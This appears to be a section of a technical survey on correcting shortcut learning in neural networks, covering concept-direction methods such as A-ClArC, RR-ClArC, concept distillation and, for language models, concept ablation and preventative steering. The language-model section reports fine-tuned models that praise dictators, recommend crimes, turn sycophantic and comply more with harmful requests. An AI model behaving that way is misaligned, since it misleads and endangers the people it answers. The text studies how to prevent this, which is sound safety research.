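Accuracy on images with the artifact rose in all twelve cases, by 11 points on average, so the correction carries over from activations to real inputs. These cases include brightness and the hidden message, two artifacts without a location, for which a mask would have to cover the whole image. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.7 points on average, but by 6.5 for EfficientNet on the skin images. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss because the direction of an artifact can overlap with useful concepts.

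The correction was rarely complete. It came closest for the timestamp, where two of the three networks ended within two points of their accuracy on clean images. On CelebA, two of the networks improved by less than five points and remained more than 30 points below their clean accuracy. The people wearing collars in this dataset are often dark-haired men in suits, so a network that learns to ignore the collar may still rely on the rest of the suit.

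### Right answers without insensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues also measured the corrected networks' response to the artifact direction using the TCAV score, the share of images with the artifact for which a small move along the CAV raises the class score. A network that ignores the artifact should score about 0.5. For ResNet-18 on the skin images, the score was 1.00 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.98 after A-ClArC, even though accuracy had risen by eight points. The network still responded to the artifact after A-ClArC, but its responses may have become much weaker, since the TCAV score counts only the sign of each response.

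They attribute this to A-ClArC's indirect approach. The loss penalizes wrong answers when the artifact is present, and a network can avoid them by relying more on valid evidence instead of less on the artifact. With weights of (4, 1), the toy classifier gives a malignant lesion with a plaster a score of -4 + 3 = -1, which is correct. But a plaster still adds 3 points, as it did before the correction, so a less obvious malignant lesion, with evidence of -0.5 instead of -1, would score 1 and be classified as benign.

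Independent tests of A-ClArC are scarce. Delzer and Bender left it out of their comparison of correction methods because it is mathematically almost identical to P-ClArC and because the two are hard to distinguish for many shortcut features. A watermark is either present or absent, but if the cue is a person's gender or the tint of an image, someone has to decide arbitrarily which value counts as the artifact. They also point out that computing an accurate CAV requires at least one class with samples both with and without the artifact, since otherwise h would add lesion evidence along with the plasters.

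A-ClArC also cannot correct one class without affecting the others. In the ImageNet experiment, the timestamp was a shortcut for the tench, a freshwater fish, but some other classes, such as "digital clock", legitimately depend on similar features. Dreyer and colleagues identified these classes by adding a timestamp to images and looking for a strong rise in the class score. For VGG-16, A-ClArC significantly lowered accuracy on clean images of these classes, because it adds the timestamp to samples of every class and the network learns to ignore such digits even where they are useful.

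## Penalizing sensitivity along a concept direction

After A-ClArC, a network can give the right answers and still respond to the shortcut feature, as ResNet-18 did on the skin images. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer et al.) introduces Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which instead adds a penalty on this response to the loss.

### The loss

With f(a) for the class score that the later layers compute from the activations a, and v for the CAV, the loss is

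total loss = L + λ · (∇f(a) · v)².

The term in brackets is the score's sensitivity to the concept. As in A-ClArC, the layers up to the CAV's layer stay frozen so that v still represents the concept.

In the toy skin-lesion model, the gradient is (w1, w2). With the true plaster direction v = (0, 1), the penalty is w2², and its derivative is 2·w2. If λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, each step on the penalty alone shrinks w2 by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, and leaves the lesion weight w1 unchanged. The task loss pushes w2 back up, because plasters still help the model classify the benign training images. If w1 stays at 1 and 45% of the images are benign with a plaster, the two gradients cancel when w2 is about 0.13 for λ = 1 and about 0.02 for λ = 10.

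The penalty uses the raw score, so it does not shrink as the network becomes confident. Dreyer and colleagues also tried the summed log-probabilities of the original RRR loss, but this failed to remove a timestamp shortcut on ImageNet. Replacing the square with an absolute value or a cosine made no clear difference.

Unlike a mask, a direction can represent a cue that has no location. If an X-ray is too bright, a mask would have to cover the whole image, including the bones, and RRR would penalize the network for using them. At a deeper layer, the same change in brightness may move the activations in roughly the same direction for every image. The directional penalty also applies to images without the artifact, where a mask would be empty.

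RR-ClArC adds fairly little training time because the extra gradient only has to be computed back to the CAV's layer. For EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, one pass through the data took 105 seconds with ordinary training, 108 with RR-ClArC and 1,383 with RRR. The extra time was larger in other cases, about 20% for VGG-16 by the researchers' estimate.

### Correcting one class or all classes

A network with k classes has k scores, and a vector m with one entry per class determines which of them the penalty covers:

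(∇[m · f(a)] · v)².

To correct a single class, the developer sets its entry to 1 and all others to 0. Setting every entry to 1 does not reliably correct all classes, because the sensitivities can cancel out. Suppose the toy model's score is w1·a1 + w2·a2 for "benign" and the negative of this for "malignant". The two scores always sum to zero, so the penalty is zero however much the model relies on plasters.

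Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each entry to 1 or -1 at random for every sample. If three classes have sensitivities of 2, -1 and -1, the penalty with equal signs is (2 - 1 - 1)² = 0. With random signs, the cross terms between classes average to zero, so the expected penalty is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. This covers every class with a single backward pass instead of one per class. In their tests, random signs worked slightly better than equal ones.

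### What a misaligned direction does

Suppose skin tone n varies from image to image, adding 0.8·n to the lesion activation and subtracting 0.6·n from the plaster activation. If n varies widely, a linear classifier best separates images with plasters from those without along (0.6, 0.8), because the variation cancels out in that direction. But adding a plaster still moves the activations along (0, 1).

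With v = (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is (0.6·w1 + 0.8·w2)², which is zero whenever w2 = -0.75·w1. Training on the penalty alone takes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.16, -0.12). The model now treats a plaster as evidence of malignancy and responds much less to the lesion. A benign lesion with a plaster scores 0.16 - 0.36 = -0.20, so the model classifies it as malignant. The task loss would counteract this change, but less so with a larger λ.

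The remedy is the signal-CAV, the covariance-based vector mentioned earlier:

v ∝ Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where t is the artifact label of sample x (1 or 0), and ā and t̄ are the averages of the activations and labels. For one benign lesion with a plaster, at (1, 3), and one without, at (1, 0), the averages are (1, 1.5) and 0.5. The sum is 0.5·(0, 1.5) − 0.5·(0, −1.5) = (0, 1.5), which points along the plaster direction. Variation in skin tone does not change this result on average if it is the same in both sets.

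To test the alignment of real CAVs, Dreyer and colleagues inserted an artifact into images, recorded how the activations changed, and computed the cosine similarity between the CAV and the average change. For VGG-16, signal-CAVs scored over 90% on all three data sets with artificial artifacts, while the vectors from four regression-based methods, including the usual linear classifier, scored under 60%. Similarity to the change in individual images was lower, partly because some insertions, such as a black timestamp on a dark background, had little effect.

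Simpler checks would have missed the difference. On these three data sets, attribution maps of the CAVs highlighted the artifact about equally well for signal-CAVs and two of the regression-based types. Checking how well a CAV separates images with and without the concept doesn't help either. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), which calls the signal-CAV a pattern-CAV, found that classifier-based vectors separated the samples better but aligned worse in every convolutional layer of VGG-16. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that such classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept.

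Pahde and colleagues find that the scale of the activations also causes misalignment. If one unit's values are a thousand times larger than another's, a classifier needs only a tiny weight on the larger unit, even though the concept changes that unit the most. Rescaling the activations before fitting the classifier improved the classifier-based vectors, but they remained worse than the signal-CAV.

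Better alignment usually led to better corrections. When the researchers applied RR-ClArC to VGG-16 with brightened hand X-rays, accuracy on clean images stayed at 78% with the signal-CAV but fell to 69% with the vector from a linear support vector machine, the most common choice. In one exception, with ResNet-18 on the same task, the signal-CAV raised accuracy on brightened images from 48% to 67%, but a logistic classifier's vector raised it to 74%. They suspect that other relevant signals were correlated with the direction of the artifact.

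### Results on four data sets

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC with signal-CAVs on the same four data sets as A-ClArC. The artifacts are brightness in Bone Age, a hidden message in ISIC, a timestamp in ImageNet and collars in CelebA. The table shows accuracy in percent after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The brackets in the last column show the change from ordinary fine-tuning.

| Data set | Network | With artifact: ordinary | With artifact: RRR | With artifact: RR-ClArC | Clean: RR-ClArC |
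|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 78.8 (0.0) |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 74.2 | 71.1 (-4.0) |
| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 70.3 | 77.6 (-0.6) |
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 34.9 | 42.8 | 57.0 | 74.3 (-1.9) |
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 78.5 (-3.3) |
| ISIC | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 78.7 (-5.5) |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 68.5 (-0.2) |
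| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 66.5 (-0.2) |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 70.8 | 73.9 (0.0) |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 (-0.1) |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 95.8 (-1.0) |
| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 92.0 (-4.6) |

RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artifact by 19 points on average, compared with 11 for A-ClArC. Both lost about the same accuracy on clean images, just under two points on average. RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all twelve cases, though it tied with the training-free P-ClArC in one. Its advantage over RRR was greatest for brightness, as one would expect. For collars, which a mask can outline, the advantage was at most two points, within the margin of error.

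The penalty also reduced the sensitivity more than A-ClArC did. For ResNet-18 on the skin images, the average size of the response along the CAV fell by 78% with A-ClArC and by almost 99% with RR-ClArC. The TCAV score was still 0.76 after RR-ClArC, well above the ideal of 0.5, but this score makes the correction look much weaker than it was because it ignores the size of the response.

These results depend on a good choice of λ, and the best value varied widely. On Bone Age, it was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5·10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy on images with the artifact rose with λ up to a point and then fell, so a developer has to test many values on data that reveal the shortcut.

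Real plasters gave less convincing results. In the experiments by Pahde and colleagues, RR-ClArC with a signal-CAV reduced the share of VGG-16's attribution on plasters from 51% to 31%. But when they pasted plasters into test images, ResNet-18's accuracy stayed at 79%, and EfficientNet-B0's fell from 82% to 79%. These two networks had relied little on plasters, so there was little to correct.

### Timestamps that are useful to other classes

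On ImageNet, A-ClArC made VGG-16 worse at recognising digital clocks and other classes for which digits like those in the timestamp are valid evidence. Accuracy on these classes hardly changed when Dreyer and colleagues used RR-ClArC with m set to the tench class alone, but it fell as it had with A-ClArC when they applied RR-ClArC to all classes. Avoiding this loss therefore depends on limiting m to the class the shortcut affects, which the developer has to know. RRR can also target a single class, but only for artifacts that a mask can outline.

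### Local gradients and entangled concepts

The penalty measures how the score responds to a very small move along v. The curved classifier described earlier has a slope of zero at every training image, with or without plasters, so its penalty is zero even though a plaster adds 3 points to the score. A-ClArC would expose this fault because it moves the activations by the full amount that a plaster shifts them.

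A result on CelebA shows that near-zero sensitivity can be misleading. After RR-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0's average sensitivity along the collar direction rounded to 0.00. Yet the share of attribution on the collar had only fallen from 26% to 21%, and accuracy on people with collars was still 14 points below accuracy on clean images. The network may have responded to larger changes along v, or the CAV may have missed part of how a collar affects the activations. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

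The opposite risk is removing too much. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer network that mixes up colour patterns typical of lesions with natural variation in skin tone. If two concepts share a direction, a penalty on one also suppresses the other. This may be why EfficientNet-B0 scored 5.5 points lower on clean skin images with RR-ClArC.

The signal-CAV does not solve this problem. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, put timestamps on some CelebA photographs and added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The difference between the averages of the images with and without a timestamp then contains the whole effect of a timestamp plus 40% of the effect of a box, however many images there are.

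Their solution is to compute the CAVs of all labelled concepts together, with an extra loss that pushes the vectors to be at right angles to each other. They tested it with P-ClArC. With the ordinary signal-CAV, accuracy dropped significantly on clean images and improved only slightly on images with timestamps. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both. The same change should help RR-ClArC, since both methods act along the CAV, but Erogullari and colleagues did not test that. Their solution requires labels for the concepts that the correction should not affect. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, but most medical collections have far fewer.

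### Concept Distillation

RR-ClArC computes its CAV from training images with and without the artifact, preferably all from one class. This is impossible if every image in the class has the shortcut, as in the coloured version of MNIST where every zero in the training set is red. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, instead compute the CAV from a separate set of about 150 images, such as patches of colour compared with random shapes. They add the penalty

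|cos(∇L(a), v)|,

where ∇L(a) is the gradient of a loss with respect to the activations. With the cross-entropy as that loss, the toy model's gradient is (p − y)·(w1, w2). The factor p − y affects only the length of the gradient, so the cosine does not depend on how confident the prediction is. But as with the cosine version of RRR, training can lower the penalty by raising w1: it is 0.71 at (1, 1) and 0.24 at (4, 1).

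The full method makes two more changes. The first replaces the cross-entropy with the average squared distance between a sample's activations and a few typical activation patterns of its class, called prototypes. The gradient then points from the average prototype to the sample. A benign lesion with a plaster, at (1, 3), differs from the benign average of (1, 1.5) only along the plaster direction, so its penalty is 1, the maximum. This version changes how the network represents plasters, whereas RR-ClArC changes how later layers use that representation.

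The second change is to take the CAV from another network. Gupta and colleagues found that the biased network did not distinguish the concept "red" from red zeros. They therefore used DINO, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled images, as a teacher, and trained a small network to translate DINO's activations into the biased network's activations.

The table shows test accuracy in percent. ColorMNIST inverts the colours in the test set. DecoyMNIST has the grey corner squares, and TextureMNIST gives each digit its own texture in training but a random one in testing.

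| Data set | Ordinary | RRR | CDEP | Concept Distillation, no teacher | Concept Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 41.8 |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.8 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 98.6 |
| TextureMNIST | 11.2 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 38.7 | 48.8 |

The method helped most where colour or texture covered the digit and masks were useless. On ColorMNIST, the concept loss without prototypes or a teacher reached only 10.0% accuracy, no better than random guessing, so most of the gain came from these additions. When Gupta and colleagues also added the RRR penalty, accuracy rose, but only to 50.9% on ColorMNIST and 56.6% on TextureMNIST. On photographs of faces, where the network had learned to tell women from men by age, accuracy on old women and young men rose from 56.9% to 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

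The teacher must have learned the concept without learning the same bias. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with small networks trained on coloured digits. When colour matched the digit in 5% of the teacher's training images, the corrected network reached 40.5% accuracy. When it matched in 90%, accuracy was 23.2%, lower than with no teacher. A teacher trained on ordinary grey digits gave only 23.6%, because its training images contained no colour.

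Gupta and colleagues also report lower TCAV scores as evidence of success, but these are hard to interpret. On ColorMNIST, the score before the correction was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected of a network that ignores colour, even though colour had driven the network's accuracy to almost zero. For age, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.13, which is further from 0.5 and suggests that the network now responded to age in the opposite direction.

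The same kind of loss can strengthen valid concepts. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) computes CAVs for signs of disease and penalizes activations that point away from the space these vectors span. To keep other concepts out of the CAVs, the researchers paste patches of diseased tissue onto images of healthy eyes and compare the results with images given healthy patches. The method made networks more robust to artificial shortcuts in simple shapes and in eye scans. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, but experts have to list the valid concepts. The loss discourages the network from using any valid evidence they leave out.

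## Concept directions in the fine-tuning of language models

A language model that generates text can pick up unwanted patterns from its training data differently from a classifier. If the fine-tuning examples share a trait besides the skill they are meant to teach, the model may show that trait even on topics that don't appear in the examples. Two methods from 2025 use a concept direction to prevent this. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the trait's direction from the activations during training, while preventative steering adds it.

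### Emergent misalignment

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared.

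*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as shortcut learning. Every example combines a task, writing insecure code, with a persona, a programmer who hides flaws on purpose. The training loss therefore cannot separate the two, just as it cannot separate shape from colour when every zero is red.

### Removing the direction during training

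Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 and tested it on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue as well as on emergent misalignment. It has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations. One way is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Another is a sparse autoencoder.
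2. Interpret the directions and select those that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the model while projecting these directions out of the activations.
4. Switch the projection off and use the model normally.

If the columns of V are the selected directions, with length 1 and at right angles to each other, the projection replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − VVᵀa.

In the toy skin-lesion classifier, projecting out the plaster direction moves a benign lesion with a plaster from (1, 3) to (1, 0). Training then leaves w2 unchanged, as it does when the plaster images are deleted. If w2 started at 0, the model stays free of the shortcut, but if it started at 1, the shortcut returns when the projection ends. A-ClArC would push w2 towards 0. This suggests that CAFT is better at preventing a shortcut than at removing one the model already has, though the comparison is inferred from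 the formulas and is not a published result.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report its effect on task performance in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 4.0% misaligned answers and insecure code on 93.9% of the coding prompts. CAFT with PCA directions reduced these to 0.5% and 84.8%, and CAFT with sparse autoencoders reduced them to 2.4% and 87.3%. Because the model was being trained to write insecure code, the lower share of insecure code counts as a loss in task performance.

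Two replications used directions for a misaligned persona instead of searching for candidates. Drake and Eberstadt removed one such direction while fine-tuning the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Across three training runs, 0.8–2.0% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1–10.0% when they removed a random direction. They report the rate of insecure code for only one run, in which the model still wrote it almost as often as the control (8.0% against 10.4%).

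Nadaf computed four persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning. The directions came from differences in the model's activations when it processed the same answer after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Projecting them out while the model trained on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas projecting out four random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Projecting out the persona directions only after training, while the model generated its answers, removed just 36% of the misalignment.

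The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had trained on, and its adherence score fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf points out that this score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it had to fall when alignment improved. Reckless advice is also plausibly part of the misaligned persona. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model would have kept a useful skill.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of directions

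A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The amount of each direction is called a feature. People or a language model can look at the inputs that activate a feature and decide what it represents, so nobody has to name a concept in advance.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated this step for chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the 1,152 training images showed a chest drain, which treats the condition, if and only if the lung had collapsed. They kept the 120 of the autoencoder's 12,288 features that best separated the two classes, then had a language model rate how spurious each one was. The features rated as spurious responded to drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

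The researchers used these ratings to find directions and penalized the classifier's sensitivity to them. Ordinary training reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training on data with groups of equal size reached 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Each group had only 25 test patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points and small differences mean little.

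The choice of features matters as much as their number. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) found that blocking artifact-related features during the fine-tuning of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

Features can also mix concepts. *Aligned Training* (2026) used a benchmark in which a classifier predicts someone's profession from an autoencoder's features, with gender as a shortcut. The benchmark deletes the gender features and then measures accuracy on balanced data. The results depended on how the autoencoder was trained and how many features it used at once, so the same ablation may remove more valid evidence with one autoencoder than with another.

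A dictionary can also become outdated during training. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96, but the similarity of the autoencoder's features fell as low as 0.557.

### Adding the direction during training

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure. A language model answers questions under prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. During fine-tuning, the software adds it to the activations h of one layer at every token (a word or part of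 a word):

h̃ = h + εv,

where ε sets the strength. After training, the vector is no longer added.

Adding a trait's vector during training can keep the model from learning the trait, because the weights then have less of it to supply. Suppose one number measures the trait, and the training data fit best when it is 3. The weights contribute w, which starts at 0, and the vector contributes ε, so the loss is (3 − w − ε)². Without the vector (ε = 0), training raises w to 3. With ε = 2, training raises w only to 1, which is what remains after the vector is removed. With ε = 5, w falls to −2, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it had at the start.

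Grant and colleagues observed both effects in Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning on strongly "evil" answers, another language model rated its answers 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Steering with ε = 2 reduced the score to 33.3, and ε = 9 reduced it to 2.8. Steering with a random vector of the same length preserved 98% of the trait. In a model that was already evil, steering with ε = 2 reduced the trait by 61 points compared with further ordinary training.

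The gradients partly support the simple explanation. Without steering, training pushed the activations along the persona vector, and with steering at ε = 2 it pushed them the other way. But when the researchers removed the part of the gradient along the persona vector from a steered training run, the evil score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, far below the 90.0 of a run without steering, so some of the protection must come from another effect.

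The sign of the vector matters. In the toy calculation, subtracting 2 instead of adding it would raise w to 5. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar reversal when they fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. Subtracting the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter one. They conclude that removing the direction is not a general remedy, but Nadaf notes that subtracting a vector differs from projecting it out.

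Like A-ClArC, preventative steering adds a concept direction during training and omits it afterwards. The following comparison is again an inference from their formulas. A-ClArC adds the artifact only to random samples, because otherwise the network could adapt to the artifact's constant presence and its scores would shift once the artifact was gone. Preventative steering instead relies on that shift. The weights adapt to activations that already contain the trait, so removing the vector leaves the model with less of the trait.

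### Costs to other abilities and to safety

Strong steering can also block things the model should learn. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil training answers in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, while steering with ε = 2 produced only 50.8%. The method failed for some traits. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B.

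Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues confirmed this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). When they changed the steering strength for a trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points and the answers remained coherent. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Fine-tuning without steering raised trait expression to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results with the strongest steering.

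| Model | Trait | Trait expression after steering (%) | Harmful requests answered: no steering (%) | Harmful requests answered: steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
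| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Steering against hallucination affected the models' refusals far more than it affected hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this damage. But in Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy raised compliance on a different set of unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise.

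### When the concept moves out of the chosen directions

Both methods use fixed directions, but fine-tuning usually changes the layers that produce the activations, so A-ClArC freezes those layers. Fel and colleagues examined what happens when all the weights can change, using an image network and a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird.

When training penalized sensitivity along a fixed background direction, the network began to encode the background along a different one. Recomputing the direction during training countered this, and updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

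Projection methods failed in another way. One of them, LEACE, makes the average activations the same for land and water backgrounds, so that no linear classifier can tell them apart. Suppose, however, that two units have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for water and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for land, each equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), but the product of the two values is always 1 for water and −1 for land. The network encoded the background in a similar way. After LEACE, a new linear classifier at the same layer detected the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear classifiers could detect the background again.

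There is less evidence for language models. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a method that stops the weights from changing along a labelled persona direction. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the insecure code and 3.3% after two. They attribute the higher rate to the model encoding the persona in new directions. They did not measure those directions, and their method constrains gradients instead of activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about CAFT.

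### Removing the correlation instead of the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object to CAFT in principle. The model may need the concept for valid purposes, so training should prevent new reliance on it without deleting it. Their alternative, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the dominant pattern in the change to each weight matrix, in the form of an output direction u and an input direction v. It then discards this model and repeats the fine-tuning, removing that pattern from every gradient g:

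g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern g contains. Nobody has to label the concept, but the method assumes that the unwanted trait is the dominant pattern and that the task is spread over many weaker ones. On insecure code, GRASP reduced misalignment to 0.0% and kept task performance at 92.3%, better than either version of CAFT on both measures.

Nadaf constrained gradients using persona directions found in the activations, but misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the constraint. GRASP instead uses directions from the weight changes. The direction that represents a trait in the activations may therefore differ from the direction in which training changes the weights to produce that trait.

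### Comparisons on traits that both generalize

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, criticize emergent misalignment as a test because any method that limits generalization looks good when the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one is its generalization. In nine experiments with five model families, they instead paired a wanted and an unwanted trait that both generalize, such as answering in French and being misaligned. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Their own method, which temporarily attaches a small set of weights trained to show the unwanted trait, did better than both. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied greatly between experiments.

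Some defences do not use concept directions. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in selected safety data, as little as 5%, limited misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task. This is a simple alternative if developers can find examples of the behaviour they want.

Such examples are harder to choose when the training data do not visibly contain the unwanted trait. Fel and colleagues studied the language model OLMo 3 as it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It became more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers to be sycophantic. Filtering the data barely helped, and preventative steering gave moderate results. The best method penalized

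((∇s · v)(a · v))²,

where s measures how strongly the model prefers the chosen answer and v is the sycophancy direction. This is the squared sensitivity from RR-ClArC, multiplied by the squared amount of the concept in the activations a. It kept sycophancy near its level before this training stage while preserving almost all of the gains on general benchmarks, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

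## Feedback on symbolic explanations

A concept direction can represent the colour grey, but it doesn't tie that colour to a particular object in a scene. An attribution map can highlight an object, but it doesn't show which of the object's properties mattered. Suppose a network should recognise a scene by a large cube, but relies on the cube being grey. The cube's colour, size and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the cube looks right whichever property the network uses.

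Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, demonstrate the problem using coloured digits like those described earlier. Their network reached 100% accuracy in training but 23% on a test set with different colours. When the network misread a zero as a nine because of the digit's colour, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, so a user could find nothing in the map to correct.

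The proposed solution is a neuro-symbolic model, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as "cube" and "grey". If its explanation is that the prediction depends on the cube because it is grey, the user can object to the colour alone.

### From a picture to a table

The system consists of two networks. The first, based on Slot Attention, divides its encoding of the image into slots, one for each object, and predicts each object's shape, size, material, colour and position. These predictions form a table with one row per object. The second network, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from this table, regardless of the order of the rows. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, but with a separate set of concepts for each object.

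The system explains a prediction by using integrated gradients to compute an attribution for each cell of the table. This method gradually raises the cells from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient for each cell along the way, and multiplies that average by the cell's value. The system can also show where the important objects are, because each slot has an attention map over the image.

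The user's feedback becomes a mask over the cells, and one rule can cover a single image, a class or the whole data set. The full loss allows feedback on both networks:

total loss = L + λ · Σ r(Aᵛ, eʰ) + (1 − λ) · Σ r(Aˢ, eᵍ).

L is the ordinary task loss, eʰ is the explanation over pixels, and eᵍ is the explanation over table cells. Aᵛ and Aˢ are the corresponding masks, r is a penalty, and λ divides the weight between the two kinds of feedback. For cells the model should not use, r is the RRR penalty applied to table cells instead of pixels. It is the squared derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each masked cell. In their experiments, Stammer and colleagues corrected only the second network. They had pretrained the first on scenes with labelled objects and assumed that its tables were nearly perfect.

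### One CLEVR-Hans image

To test the method, the researchers made CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes with 3,000 training images each:

- **Class 1** contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images.
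- **Class 2** contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training and validation but can be metal or rubber in the test images.
- **Class 3** contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no shortcut.

Take a training image of class 1 with a large grey cube, a large red cylinder and a small blue sphere. Part of its table looks like this:

| Object | Large | Cube | Cylinder | Sphere | Grey | Red | Blue |
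|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose, as a simplification, that the second network scores class 1 by adding 3 for each grey object, 1 for each cube and 1 for each cylinder, then subtracting 3, and that the other two classes score 0. The image then scores 2 for class 1, which gives that class a probability of 0.79. The attributions for this score are 3 for the cube's "grey" cell and 1 each for the "cube" and "cylinder" cells. If the cube were green, the score would be -1 and the probability 0.16, so the network would choose another class.

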